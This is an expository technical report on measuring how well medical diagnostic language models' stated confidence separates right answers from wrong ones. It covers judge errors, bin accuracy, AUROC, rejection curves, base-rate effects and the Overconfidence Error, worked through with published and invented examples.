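The effect of judge errors on bin accuracy is easiest to work out for yes-or-no verdicts. Let a be the true accuracy of a bin, s the chance that the judge passes a right answer and t the chance that it fails a wrong one. The judge passes a share a·s of the answers correctly and a share (1 − a)(1 − t) by mistake, so

observed accuracy = a·s + (1 − a)(1 − t)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues use this relation in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) to show that the raw score overestimates accuracy when true accuracy is low and underestimates it when true accuracy is high. The table applies the relation to three invented judges.

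| True bin accuracy | Even-handed judge (s = 0.9, t = 0.9) | Lenient judge (s = 0.9, t = 0.7) | Strict judge (s = 0.7, t = 0.98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 36% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 82% | 84% | 63% |

All three judges shrink the measured accuracy gap between any two bins. The true gap is multiplied by s + t − 1, so the even-handed judge turns a gap of 80 points into 64. A model whose "high" answers are right 90% of the time would appear overconfident with any of these judges, especially the strict one.

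A tester who knows s and t can reverse the calculation:

a = (observed accuracy + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

For the even-handed judge, an observed accuracy of 82% is corrected to (0.82 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8, or 90%. Estimating s and t requires a set of answers that both people and the judge have marked. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with s = 0.9, t = 0.7 and an observed accuracy of 30%, narrowing the uncertainty range to ten percentage points takes about 200 such answers, no matter how many others the judge has marked alone. Estimates based on one model's answers may also be wrong for another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines this problem.

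### Measured errors on medical diagnoses

Recent measurements suggest judges do best when the right answer is clear-cut. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025), a judge's yes-or-no verdicts on diagnoses matched the consensus of three physicians in every sampled case. Nori and colleagues compared their judge with physicians on 112 diagnoses and found five disagreements. In four of them, the judge marked as wrong an answer that the physicians considered correct.

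The chest-pain study by Wu and colleagues found much larger differences. An emergency physician and a judge scored the same 400 diagnoses on a five-point scale, with 4 or more counting as correct. Accuracy was 58.5% by the physician's scores and 46.0% by the judge's. After the team revised the scoring instructions to bring the judge closer to the physician, the judge's figure rose to 54.8%, and exact agreement between their scores rose from 33.8% to 50.0%.

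The revised judge was still weakest on partially correct diagnoses. Of the 55 diagnoses the physician had scored 3, it gave only nine the same score. It scored 29 lower, at 1 or 2, and 17 higher, at 4 or 5, so those 17 counted as right instead of wrong.

These counts put limits on s and t. The physician considered 234 diagnoses right and 166 wrong, while the judge passed 219, including at least 17 of the wrong ones. It therefore passed at most 202 of the 234 right answers (86%) and failed at most 149 of the 166 wrong ones (90%). The judge in the table with 90% for both is slightly better than this real one. The real judge might do worse on new cases, because the team adjusted the instructions using these same 400 diagnoses.

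Some of this disagreement would remain if the judge were human. *ER-Reason* (2025) reports 54% exact agreement between physicians who scored lists of possible diagnoses from emergency-room notes. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), diagnosis scores from a jury of language models had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the original expert panel's scores, compared with 0.40 for a second human panel. When a judge is marked wrong for disagreeing with one physician, a second physician might therefore have agreed with the judge.

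### When the judge can read the confidence word

The flattening formula uses the same s and t for every bin, but their true values may differ between bins if the judge is shown the model's confidence. In Zhan and colleagues' published prompt, the judge receives the model's whole output, including the confidence word, and scores that word and the diagnosis together.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested how language models judge answers to general-knowledge questions when phrases of certainty or doubt are added. The phrases didn't change whether the answers were right, and human verdicts didn't depend on them. But Llama-3-8B, a small model acting as judge, marked 90.1% of GPT-4's right answers as right when they sounded certain and only 47.8% when they sounded doubtful. It marked 61.6% of the wrong answers as wrong when they sounded certain and 87.2% when they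 sounded doubtful.

A judge with those rates can make an uninformative confidence word look useful. Suppose half the "low" answers and half the "high" answers are right. If the judge treats "low" like a phrase of doubt and "high" like a phrase of certainty, the formula gives observed accuracies of 30% for "low" and 64% for "high". With the rates for the larger Llama-3-70B, they would be 58% and 60%. The size of any effect in the 50-case check is unknown, because Zhan's judge is between these two models in size and comes from another family, and the confidence word is in a separate field rather than in the answer's wording.

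The supporting argument can influence the judge too. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 judges rejected wrong answers less often when these came with a plausible explanation, by about 13 percentage points on average. Zhan's judge reads a full argument for each diagnosis, though it can check the diagnosis against the reference.

Testers can prevent both problems by giving the judge only the diagnosis. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) first separates the answer from the confidence and reasoning, then has the judge compare only the answer with the key. *TeleMedBench* (2026) tells its judge to ignore diagnostic certainty, which is simpler but works only if the judge follows the instruction. Zhan's output format would make the separation easy, because the final diagnosis already has its own field.

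## Accuracy and share of cases at each confidence level

Once every answer has a confidence word and a verdict, the rest of the test is mostly counting. Let N be the number of answers, nₖ the number in bin k, and rₖ the number in that bin that are right. Then

bin accuracy: aₖ = rₖ / nₖ

bin share: sₖ = nₖ / N

A doctor can use bin accuracy to see how often answers marked "high" are right, and bin share to see how often to expect a "high" answer. If the judge gives partial credit, rₖ is the sum of the credits in the bin. Bin share is a fraction of answers rather than patients, so a case that the model answers five times can contribute to more than one bin.

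Multiplying each accuracy by its share and adding up the results gives the overall accuracy, A:

Σₖ sₖ aₖ = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (rₖ / nₖ) = Σₖ rₖ / N = A

In any published table, the accuracies at each confidence level, weighted by their shares of cases, should add up to the overall accuracy. If they don't, the table contains a mistake or leaves out some answers, perhaps because they had no usable confidence word.

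### The 50-case check in full

Zhan and colleagues tested whether their three-stage curriculum had made the confidence word informative or had only taught the model to fill in the field. They compared two versions of Qwen2.5-3B. The curriculum version learned first to list the findings and rank candidate diagnoses, then to argue for the top candidate and against the others, and finally to state its confidence and the final diagnosis. The single-stage version learned to produce the complete output from the start. Both versions could write a confidence word, so the same test works for both.

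The single-stage and curriculum versions differed in more than the order of training, so this check can't isolate the effect of staging. The single-stage version made three passes through its training examples. The curriculum version made one pass per stage, but as the paper defines the datasets, each stage keeps the examples from earlier stages. It would therefore have trained on each case six times, but only once with the complete output.

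The table covers each version's 250 answers, five for each case.

| Version | Measure | Low | Medium | High | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stage | Answers (share) | 82 (32.8%) | 101 (40.4%) | 67 (26.8%) | 250 |
| Single-stage | Accuracy | 28.5% | 33.4% | 35.2% | 32.3% |
| Curriculum | Answers (share) | 111 (44.4%) | 96 (38.4%) | 43 (17.2%) | 250 |
| Curriculum | Accuracy | 14.3% | 43.8% | 82.2% | 37.3% |

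The totals are consistent:

single-stage: 0.328 × 28.5 + 0.404 × 33.4 + 0.268 × 35.2 = 32.3

curriculum: 0.444 × 14.3 + 0.384 × 43.8 + 0.172 × 82.2 = 37.3

Zhan and colleagues point out that the curriculum version's accuracy rises from "low" to "medium" to "high", but so does the single-stage version's. Both would pass a test that checked only this order. So would about one in six models that assigned confidence levels at random, since three levels can be ordered by accuracy in six ways.

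The size of the steps is what separates the two versions. From "low" to "medium" and from "medium" to "high", accuracy rises by 4.9 and 1.8 points in the single-stage version, and by 29.5 and 38.4 points in the curriculum version. If a word carried no information, every bin would have roughly the overall accuracy, and all three single-stage bins are within four points of it. (How far chance could move these figures is a matter for a later section.)

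Multiplying the accuracy at each confidence level by the number of answers at that level gives the number of right answers, and the rest are wrong. The counts aren't whole numbers, probably because the accuracies include partial credit. An answer with half credit would count as half right and half wrong.

| Version | Answers | Low | Medium | High | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stage | Right | 23.4 | 33.7 | 23.6 | 80.7 |
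| Single-stage | Wrong | 58.6 | 67.3 | 43.4 | 169.3 |
| Curriculum | Right | 15.9 | 42.0 | 35.3 | 93.3 |
| Curriculum | Wrong | 95.1 | 54.0 | 7.7 | 156.7 |

The curriculum version got only about 13 more answers right than the single-stage version. The larger change is in how well its confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones. Its "low" level is as useful as its "high" level. A doctor who set aside every "low" answer would discard 17% of the right answers and 61% of the wrong ones, compared with 29% and 35% for the single-stage version.

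### AUROC from three bins

AUROC turns these steps into a single number. The calculation pairs every right answer with every wrong answer and compares their confidence words. Write R and W for the numbers of right and wrong answers, with L, M and H for the three bins:

AUROC = [R_H × (W_L + W_M) + R_M × W_L + ½ × (R_L × W_L + R_M × W_M + R_H × W_H)] / (R × W)

The curriculum version has 93.3 × 156.7, or about 14,618, pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence level in 9,269 pairs, and the two answers have the same level in 4,049. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (9,269 + 2,025) / 14,618, or 0.77.

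| Version | Right answer higher | Tie | Wrong answer higher | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stage | 36% | 34% | 30% | 0.53 |
| Curriculum | 63% | 28% | 9% | 0.77 |

The single-stage version is barely better than the 0.5 that an uninformative word would get.

With only three confidence words, ties are common. Leaving out the tied pairs would raise the two figures to 0.55 and 0.88, but it would ignore every pair of answers with the same confidence word. Breaking ties by position in the file is worse, because the result then depends on the order in which the data was saved.

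Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, measured how much the order of tied cases can matter. They asked MedGemma to name the tissue type in small image patches from bowel cancer slides and to state its confidence from 0 to 100. They then ranked 1,800 patches by confidence and averaged the accuracy on the remaining patches as they progressively removed the least confident ones. Across 200 random orderings of the tied patches, this average ranged from 0.328 to 0.386, even though the model's answers and confidence were identical each time. They resolved this by using the expected value over all possible orderings, which is also the idea behind counting a tie as half in the AUROC.

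A model can reach an AUROC of 0.77 because its confidence separates easy cases from hard ones, or because it separates right answers from wrong ones on the same case. Suppose a model answers each case five times. It gets every easy case right all five times, always with "high" confidence, and every hard case wrong all five times, always with "low". Its AUROC is 1, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose between two answers about the same patient. It may still be useful to a doctor deciding which patients to check first.

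*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) separates the two abilities by comparing right and wrong attempts only at the same level of question difficulty. Stated confidence still had an average AUROC of 0.74 across four models and nine benchmarks, so at least in those models it reflected more than difficulty. Zhan and colleagues could make a similar comparison using their five answers per case, but their published table pools all the cases.

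### Why the shares belong beside the accuracies

Two more invented models, C and D, each answer 250 questions and get 100 right. Model C gives "high" confidence for almost all of its answers, and Model D for almost none.

| Invented model | Word | Answers (share) | Right answers | Bin accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | High | 240 (96%) | 99 | 41% |
| C | Low | 10 (4%) | 1 | 10% |
| D | High | 10 (4%) | 9 | 90% |
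| D | Low | 240 (96%) | 91 | 38% |

Accuracy at each confidence level can mislead without the share of cases at that level. "High" answers are right 31 points more often than "low" ones in Model C and 52 points more often in Model D, yet the AUROCs are only 0.53 and 0.54, respectively. Model C labels nearly every answer "high", and most of those answers are wrong. A doctor could rely on "high" from Model D but would see it only once in 25 answers. Both AUROCs are about the same as that of the single-stage version in the 50-case check, whose bins differ in accuracy by less than seven points.

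If a table has only two confidence levels and omits the share of cases at each, a reader can calculate the shares from the accuracies. When overall accuracy is A, and the accuracies of "high" and "low" are h and l, the share of "high" cases is (A − l) / (h − l). This doesn't work with three levels, because many different combinations of shares give the same overall accuracy.

Real models resemble Model C more often than Model D. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 161 questions about laboratory images such as gels and cell counts. The models rated their confidence from 1 ("very low") to 5 ("very high"), with 4 and 5 counted as high. The paper reports the share of high-confidence answers alongside the accuracies. Two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5, gave high confidence to more than 96% of their answers. Even with three attempts at each question, that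 would leave fewer than 20 answers with lower confidence, which Lau and colleagues judged too few for a reliable comparison. In the other seven models they plotted, high-confidence answers were about 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the rest, but no model got more than about 30% of its high-confidence answers right.

The share of cases at a confidence level also doesn't determine their accuracy. *Jev-ToM* (2026) tests a model's reasoning about what other people believe, keeping only the answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.90. On each of two tests, this kept about 47% of the answers, but the error rate among them was 1.8% on one test and 34.9% on the other. On a third test, the answers kept had no errors, but there were only 33 of them.

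Accuracy can rise at every confidence level without the model getting any more answers right. Suppose a model marks 100 answers "high", of which 80 are right, and 100 "low", of which 20 are right. Its developers then change the prompt so that 20 of the "high" answers, ten of them right, become "low". Accuracy rises from 80% to 87.5% (70 of 80) in the "high" bin and from 20% to 25% (30 of 120) in the "low" bin, but the total number of right answers is still 100. Readers can tell that answers have moved only if the report also gives the share of cases in each bin, which for "high" falls from 50% to 40%.

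### When stated confidence takes few values

Asking for a percentage instead of one of three words doesn't necessarily give a finer scale. In Sinhal and colleagues' main test, MedGemma could choose any whole number from 0 to 100 for each of 10,004 patches. It used only four values and gave 96% of the patches the same one. As a result, 92% of all pairs of patches were tied, and the AUROC was 0.499. Gemma-3, the general model from which MedGemma was developed, used nine values under the same prompt. Only 33% of its pairs were tied, and its AUROC was 0.698, although it named fewer tissues correctly (35.5% against MedGemma's 40.6%).

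MedGemma's average confidence stayed between 94.8% and 96.4% whichever tissue it named, but its accuracy ranged from 23% to 68% across the five tissues it named most often. Ranking patches by the model's accuracy for the named tissue would have separated correct answers from wrong ones much better than ranking them by confidence. Recalibration reduced the expected calibration error from 0.553 to about 0.01, but it couldn't help much because it gave nearly every patch a confidence of about 41%, which makes MedGemma like Model A from the start of this report.

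The prompt was partly responsible for the failure. The team had chosen it for how well it classified tissues, without looking at confidence. A variant that required step-by-step reasoning raised the AUROC to 0.61 on a subset of 1,800 patches, though it had the lowest accuracy of the five variants they compared. A test of the model's confidence words under one prompt therefore doesn't apply to another prompt.

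Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found the same pattern outside medicine. In their Amazon study, Qwen3-32B labelled 872 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and stated its confidence as a percentage. It used eight different values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. On three larger datasets it used 11 or 12 values. Across the four datasets, its five most common values covered 92% of its answers on average, and the equivalent figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 96%. Switching on step-by-step reasoning made little difference.

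A model that uses only a few confidence values allows only a few cutoffs between answers to accept and answers to reject. A hospital might accept the model's confident answers and send the rest to a doctor. A rejection curve shows how the accuracy of the accepted answers changes as the hospital rejects more of the least confident ones. On the film reviews, rejecting 205 of the 872 answers left an accuracy of 97.9%. The next possible cutoff rejected 345 and left 98.7%, so reaching 98% meant rejecting 140 more answers, although the previous cutoff was only 0.1 percentage points short.

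The same problem is worse in the 50-case check. The curriculum version is 37.3% accurate with nothing rejected, 55.7% after rejecting "low", and 82.2% after rejecting "medium" as well. A hospital that wanted 70% accuracy would have to reject 83% of the answers. For the single-stage version, the three accuracies are 32.3%, 34.1% and 35.2%, so rejecting nearly three-quarters of the answers raises accuracy by only 2.9 points.

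Researchers often summarise a rejection curve by the area under it, which depends on how they draw the curve between the possible cuts. Joining the points with straight lines assumes that accuracy rises gradually, while drawing steps keeps it level until the next cut. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-32B, averaging over the four datasets.

| Source of confidence | Area with straight lines (rank) | Area with steps (rank) |
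|---|---|---|
| Agreement between four answers | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) |
| Stated percentage | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) |
| Stated percentage, after asking for two guesses | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) |
| Average of four stated percentages | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) |

Agreement between answers dropped from first place to last. Token probabilities, which take many different values, didn't change. The straight-line version is common because a widely used software function uses it by default.

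Much of the inflation probably comes from the end of the curve. By convention, accuracy is 100% once every answer has been rejected, and a straight line from the last real point up to 100% adds area that doesn't correspond to any cut a hospital could use. Model A gives every answer the same confidence level and is right 60% of the time, so its area should be 0.60, but a straight line from 60% to 100% makes it 0.80. In the 50-case check, straight lines raise the area from 0.34 to 0.43 for the single-stage version, and almost all of the increase comes from the final line up to 100%. For the curriculum version, they raise it from 0.52 to 0.63, and most of the increase comes from the lines between the real cuts.

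Between real cuts, the case for steps is weaker than Merdjanovska and colleagues suggest. Steps are right for a hospital that treats all answers with the same confidence level alike. But a hospital with a fixed number of specialist appointments could fill them with all the "low" answers and a random selection of the "medium" ones, and the accuracy of the rest would rise gradually. Sinhal and colleagues describe this policy by averaging over the orders of tied answers. They also leave out the point where no answers remain, so their average avoids the artificial rise at the end.

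Merdjanovska and colleagues also got more distinct confidence values from the same output by averaging over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities, instead of using only the written number, such as "95". This gave between 630 and 2,227 distinct values per dataset. With these values, the hospital in the film-review example would need to reject only 28% of answers to reach 98% accuracy, compared with almost 40% using the written numbers. The same method should work for "low", "medium" and "high", by separating a firm "medium" from one that was nearly "high". But they tested it only on digits, and it requires access to the token probabilities.

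### How bin accuracy depends on the mix of cases

The 82.2% for "high" isn't a fixed property of the curriculum version. It also depends on how difficult the 50 cases were. Let p be the proportion of right answers that the model marks "high", and q the proportion of wrong answers that it marks "high". If the overall accuracy is A, right answers marked "high" make up pA of all answers and wrong ones make up q(1 − A), so

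accuracy of "high" = pA / (pA + q(1 − A))

For the curriculum version, p is 35.3 / 93.3, or about 38%, and q is 7.7 / 156.7, or about 5%. With A at 37.3%, the formula returns the 82% in the table. Now suppose that the model moves to harder cases and its overall accuracy drops to 20%, while p and q stay the same:

0.38 × 0.20 / (0.38 × 0.20 + 0.049 × 0.80) = 0.66

About a third of the "high" answers would then be wrong, instead of less than a fifth, even though the model uses the word in the same way. Doctors may recognise this from screening tests, where a positive result is less reliable when the disease is rare. Here, "high" corresponds to a positive result, and being right corresponds to having the disease.

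The relation is simpler in odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one:

odds in the "high" bin = (p / q) × overall odds

A "high" rating multiplies the odds of a right answer by p / q, which is 7.8 for the curriculum version and 1.1 for the single-stage version. For the curriculum version, "medium" multiplies the odds by 1.3 and "low" by 0.28. These three multipliers give the accuracy of each bin at any level of difficulty.

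| Overall accuracy | Low | Medium | High | Share marked "high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 25% | 66% | 11% |
| 29% | 10% | 35% | 76% | 14% |
| 37.3% (50-case check) | 14% | 44% | 82% | 17% |
| 60% | 30% | 66% | 92% | 25% |

The AUROC is 0.77 in every row because it depends only on how the confidence words are distributed among right answers and among wrong ones. A hospital with harder cases could therefore find the same AUROC but lower accuracy than it expected for "high" answers. If "high" were defined in advance as 80% accuracy, the same model would be well calibrated in one clinic and overconfident in another.

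The 29% row is close to the curriculum version's accuracy on the full test set of 897 cases, which was 28.95%. The single-stage version's was 26.58%. Both did better on the 50 cases, by 8.4 and 5.7 points respectively. Those cases may have been easier than average, or chance may have played a part. The methods also differed, because the full test took the most probable answer while the check sampled several. If p and q are the same on the full set, "high" answers there would be right about 76% of the time.

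The curriculum version's higher overall accuracy would by itself raise the accuracy of its "high" bin. The formula can adjust for this. If the curriculum version's overall accuracy were 32.3%, the same as the single-stage version's, its "high" answers would be right 79% of the time, compared with 35% for the single-stage version. Very little of the gap in "high" accuracy therefore comes from the difference in overall accuracy.

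These calculations assume that p and q stay constant, but they may not. A model that recognises hard cases would use "high" less often on them, for both right and wrong answers. On an unfamiliar disease, a model might instead label a larger share of its mistakes "high". If q doubled to about 10% as overall accuracy fell to 20%, the accuracy of "high" answers would fall to 49%. The phrases that Liu and colleagues tested often ranked differently by accuracy from one dataset to another, which couldn't happen if these proportions were stable.

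*Answer or Defer?* (2026), which tests stated confidence on brain scans, describes one way the accuracy at each confidence level can change. When the only answers are "yes" and "no", a model may state one more confidently than the other. Higher confidence will then go with higher accuracy wherever the more confident answer happens to be more reliable. That depends on the patients, regardless of how well the model can detect its own mistakes.

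A hypothetical tumour-detection model is right on 80% of patients with a tumour and 80% of those without. It always gives "no tumour" answers "high" confidence and "tumour" answers "low" confidence. Where one patient in ten has a tumour, its "high" answers are right 97% of the time and its "low" answers 31%. In a specialist clinic where nine in ten have one, its "high" answers are right 31% of the time and its "low" answers 97%. Overall accuracy is 80% in both places, so it does not show the reversal. A clinic would see it only by measuring accuracy at each confidence level on its own patients, or by computing that accuracy separately for each diagnosis.

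## Counting confident mistakes: the Overconfidence Error

A doctor is least likely to catch a wrong diagnosis when it is marked "high", because the label makes checking seem less necessary. Zhan and colleagues measure these mistakes with the Overconfidence Error, the percentage of all answers that are wrong but marked "high". In the 50-case check, it was 17.4% for the single-stage version and 3.1% for the curriculum version.

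Both figures follow from the three-bin table above. If s is the share of answers marked "high" and a is the accuracy of those answers, then

Overconfidence Error = s × (1 − a)

single-stage: 26.8% × 64.8% = 17.4%

curriculum: 17.2% × 17.8% = 3.1%

The published figures match this product but, like most of the bin accuracies, they can't come from whole numbers of answers. Out of 250 answers, 43 confident mistakes would give 17.2% and 44 would give 17.6%; seven would give 2.8% and eight would give 3.2%. The accuracies are probably average grades, in which case 1 − a is the average credit lost, and a near-synonym marked "high" counts as a quarter of a mistake.

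The true number of confident mistakes depends on which grades count as right. The individual grades aren't in the published table, but the averages limit what they could be. If each answer has a whole-number grade from 1 to 5, the Overconfidence Error must lie in these ranges:

| Lowest grade that counts as right | Single-stage | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (exact match) | 18–27% | 3–12% |
| 4 (near-synonym) | 14–27% | 0–6% |
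| 3 (partially correct) | 8–23% | 0–4% |

The ranges for the two versions don't overlap in any row, so the curriculum version made fewer confident mistakes on these 50 cases wherever the cutoff is set, but the size of the difference is much less certain. The calculations below count lost credit as wrong answers, as the published figures do.

### Coverage and risk

Suppose a hospital uses only the "high" answers and leaves every other case to its doctors. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) defines risk at coverage c as the error rate among the most confident fraction c of a model's decisions. For this hospital, coverage is the share of answers marked "high" and risk is the error rate among them, so the Overconfidence Error is coverage multiplied by risk. Out of every 1,000 answers from the single-stage version, the hospital would use 268, of which 174 would be wrong. From the curriculum version,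 it would use 172, of which 31 would be wrong.

The same product exists for a hospital that also uses "medium" answers, or all of them.

| Version | Answers used | Coverage | Risk | Wrong answers used, out of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stage | "High" | 26.8% | 64.8% | 17.4% |
| Single-stage | "High" and "medium" | 67.2% | 65.9% | 44.3% |
| Single-stage | All | 100% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
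| Curriculum | "High" | 17.2% | 17.8% | 3.1% |
| Curriculum | "High" and "medium" | 55.6% | 44.3% | 24.6% |
| Curriculum | All | 100% | 62.7% | 62.7% |

The curriculum version's advantage is more than fivefold if the hospital uses only "high" answers, but less than twofold if it also uses "medium" ones. The Overconfidence Error applies only to the first case.

The area under the curve of risk against coverage is the counterpart of the area under a rejection curve, except that lower is better. Tang and Chen used it to compare two versions of a medical image model. One wrote its answers as text, and they reconstructed its confidence from token probabilities. The other directly gave a probability for each possible answer. On chest X-ray findings, the area was 0.2474 for the first and 0.0126 for the second.

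That difference can't come only from better ordering by confidence. Even if a model ranks every right answer above every wrong one, an overall error rate e still gives an area of

e + (1 − e) × ln(1 − e)

An area of 0.0126 therefore requires an error rate of about 15% or less. An area of 0.2474 implies an error rate of about 25% or more, unless the confidence ranks answers worse than chance. The second version's top choices must have been right more often, which alone lowers the area. The Overconfidence Error has the same ambiguity, because it can fall when a model gets more answers right, when it chooses its confidence words better, or when it uses "high" less often.

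### Two ways to split the fall

The Overconfidence Error fell by 14.3 points between the two versions. The curriculum version used "high" less often (17.2% of answers instead of 26.8%), and its "high" answers were wrong less often (17.8% instead of 64.8%). How much of the drop comes from each change depends on which change is calculated first.

Changing the share first and then the error rate gives

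(26.8% − 17.2%) × 64.8% = 6.2 points from rarer use

17.2% × (64.8% − 17.8%) = 8.1 points from better accuracy

Changing the error rate first gives

26.8% × (64.8% − 17.8%) = 12.6 points from better accuracy

(26.8% − 17.2%) × 17.8% = 1.7 points from rarer use

The order matters because removing a "high" label helps more when the answer is more likely to be wrong. In both calculations, 9.6% of all answers lose the label. Nearly two-thirds of those answers would be wrong at the old error rate, compared with fewer than a fifth at the new rate.

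The Overconfidence Error is the area of a rectangle whose width is the share of "high" answers and whose height is their error rate. The fall in this area consists of a strip worth 1.7 points from rarer use of "high", a strip worth 8.1 from better accuracy, and a corner worth 4.5 where the two cuts overlap. Whichever change is counted first is credited with the corner, so better accuracy accounts for 57% to 88% of the fall, depending on the order. Splitting the corner equally would credit 4.0 points to rarer use and 10.3 to better accuracy, but this is only a convention.

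Neither split identifies causes, because one improvement can change both the number of "high" answers and their error rate. Suppose a model marks 100 answers "high" and 40 of them are wrong. After further training, it marks 20 of those wrong answers "medium" and changes nothing else. The number of "high" answers falls by a fifth, and their error rate falls from 40% to 25%. Either split would attribute part of the gain to rarer use of "high" and part to better accuracy among those answers, although both changes happened because the model learned to recognise some of its mistakes.

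### Three fractions with the same numerator

The number of wrong answers marked "high" can be expressed as a fraction of all answers, of the "high" answers, or of the wrong answers. These fractions are easy to confuse, and their values can differ greatly.

| Fraction | Single-stage | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and "high", out of all answers (Overconfidence Error) | 17.4% | 3.1% |
| Wrong, out of "high" answers | 64.8% | 17.8% |
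| "High", out of wrong answers | 25.6% | 4.9% |

The curriculum version's Overconfidence Error of 3.1% is the share of all its answers that are both wrong and marked "high". A hospital can use it to estimate how many confident mistakes to expect from a given number of cases. A doctor could mistake it for the chance that a "high" answer is wrong, which is 17.8%, nearly six times as high. The model marks 4.9% of its mistakes "high", which is useful for a developer to know.

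The Overconfidence Error also equals the overall error rate multiplied by that last fraction, the proportion of wrong answers marked "high". For the curriculum version, this is 62.7% × 4.9%, which again gives 3.1%. On the full test set, where its accuracy is lower (28.95%), the same proportion would give an Overconfidence Error of about 3.5%.

The fraction of wrong answers marked "high" is most informative when compared with the share of all answers marked "high". The two would be equal if the label were unrelated to accuracy. They are nearly equal for the single-stage version, at 25.6% and 26.8%, but the curriculum version marks 4.9% of its wrong answers "high", compared with 17.2% of all its answers. Assigning the same number of "high" labels at random would give the single-stage version an Overconfidence Error of 18.1%, only slightly above its actual 17.4%. It would give the curriculum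 version 10.8%, well above its actual 3.1%.

Zhan and colleagues cite the fall in the Overconfidence Error from 17.4% to 3.1% as evidence that the confidence word is a meaningful signal. The comparison with random labels is better evidence, because the error can fall without the labels becoming more informative. Changing a random half of the single-stage version's "high" labels to "medium" would reduce the error from 17.4% to about 8.7%.

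### What the metric leaves out

A model that never uses "high" has an Overconfidence Error of zero, even if all its answers are wrong. The invented Models C and D are equally accurate, but Model C, which marks nearly everything "high", has an Overconfidence Error of 56.4%, while Model D, which rarely uses "high", has one of 0.4%. An Overconfidence Error of 5% could mean that half the answers are "high" and a tenth of those are wrong, or that only 5% are "high" and all of those are wrong. Publishing the share and accuracy of the "high" answers beside the Overconfidence Error would show whether a low figure arises because "high" answers are usually right or because the model rarely gives them.

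Mistakes marked "medium" don't count toward the Overconfidence Error. In the curriculum version, they make up 21.6% of all answers, about seven times as many as the mistakes marked "high". Unless doctors check "medium" answers as carefully as "low" ones, the hospital also needs either the number of wrong answers at each level as a share of all answers, or the coverage and risk when it uses both "high" and "medium" answers.

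A model can also be underconfident, which Tang and Chen describe as reporting less certainty than its accuracy supports, so that staff review cases the model could have handled. A simple figure to report alongside the Overconfidence Error is the percentage of all answers that are right but marked "low". It was 9.3% for the single-stage version and 6.3% for the curriculum version, so the curriculum version made fewer confident mistakes without marking more right answers "low".

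Every confident mistake also counts equally, whatever harm it could do. Misnaming a harmless rash counts as much as mistaking a heart attack for indigestion. The partial credit in Zhan and colleagues' scores doesn't solve this, because it measures how close a diagnosis is to the reference, and a partially correct diagnosis can still lead to the wrong treatment. To account for harm, someone with medical knowledge has to judge what would happen if a doctor acted on each wrong answer.

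### Counting only dangerous mistakes

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, collected such judgements for RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist labelled a wrong answer option "high-risk" if acting on it could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. A stricter label, "unsafe", covers options that directly support an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation. A second radiologist labelled all the options without seeing the first set of labels.

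The team measures "dangerous overconfidence" as the percentage of questions on which a model gives a wrong answer that has one of these two labels and a confidence of at least 0.80. This confidence measures how much repeated answers agree, and it falls as they spread over several options.

Wind and colleagues tested 34 models under six conditions. In the closed-book condition, a model saw only the question and its options. In others, it also received clinician-written evidence or text retrieved by searching Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference. The first three columns of figures below are averages over the 34 models. The last is dangerous overconfidence divided by high-risk errors.

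| Condition | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence | High-risk errors that were confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 67% |
| Clinician-written evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 62% |
| The same, plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 66% |
| Single-step retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 59% |
| Multi-step retrieval | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 78% |
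| As much retrieved text as fits | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% | 57% |

Clinician-written evidence reduced dangerous overconfidence from 8.0% to 1.6%, and the rate fell in all 34 models. Almost all of the reduction came from preventing high-risk errors, since the last column shows that the remaining errors were about as likely to be confident as before. The improvement is a best case because the clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the evidence.

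Multi-step retrieval was more accurate than single-step retrieval but produced dangerous overconfidence more often, mainly because the models repeated their high-risk errors more consistently. Compared with closed-book answers, multi-step retrieval reduced dangerous overconfidence in 14 models and increased it in 18. A hospital that chose between the two retrieval systems by accuracy alone would pick the one that more often makes dangerous mistakes with confidence.

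The mistakes were also concentrated in a few questions. In the closed-book condition, more than half of the models made a high-risk error on each of the 15 worst questions. All 34 models got the worst question wrong, and 33 chose a high-risk option. Taking the majority answer from several models gives limited protection on such questions. Wind and colleagues tried four groups of three models, and on average all three members chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions without evidence.

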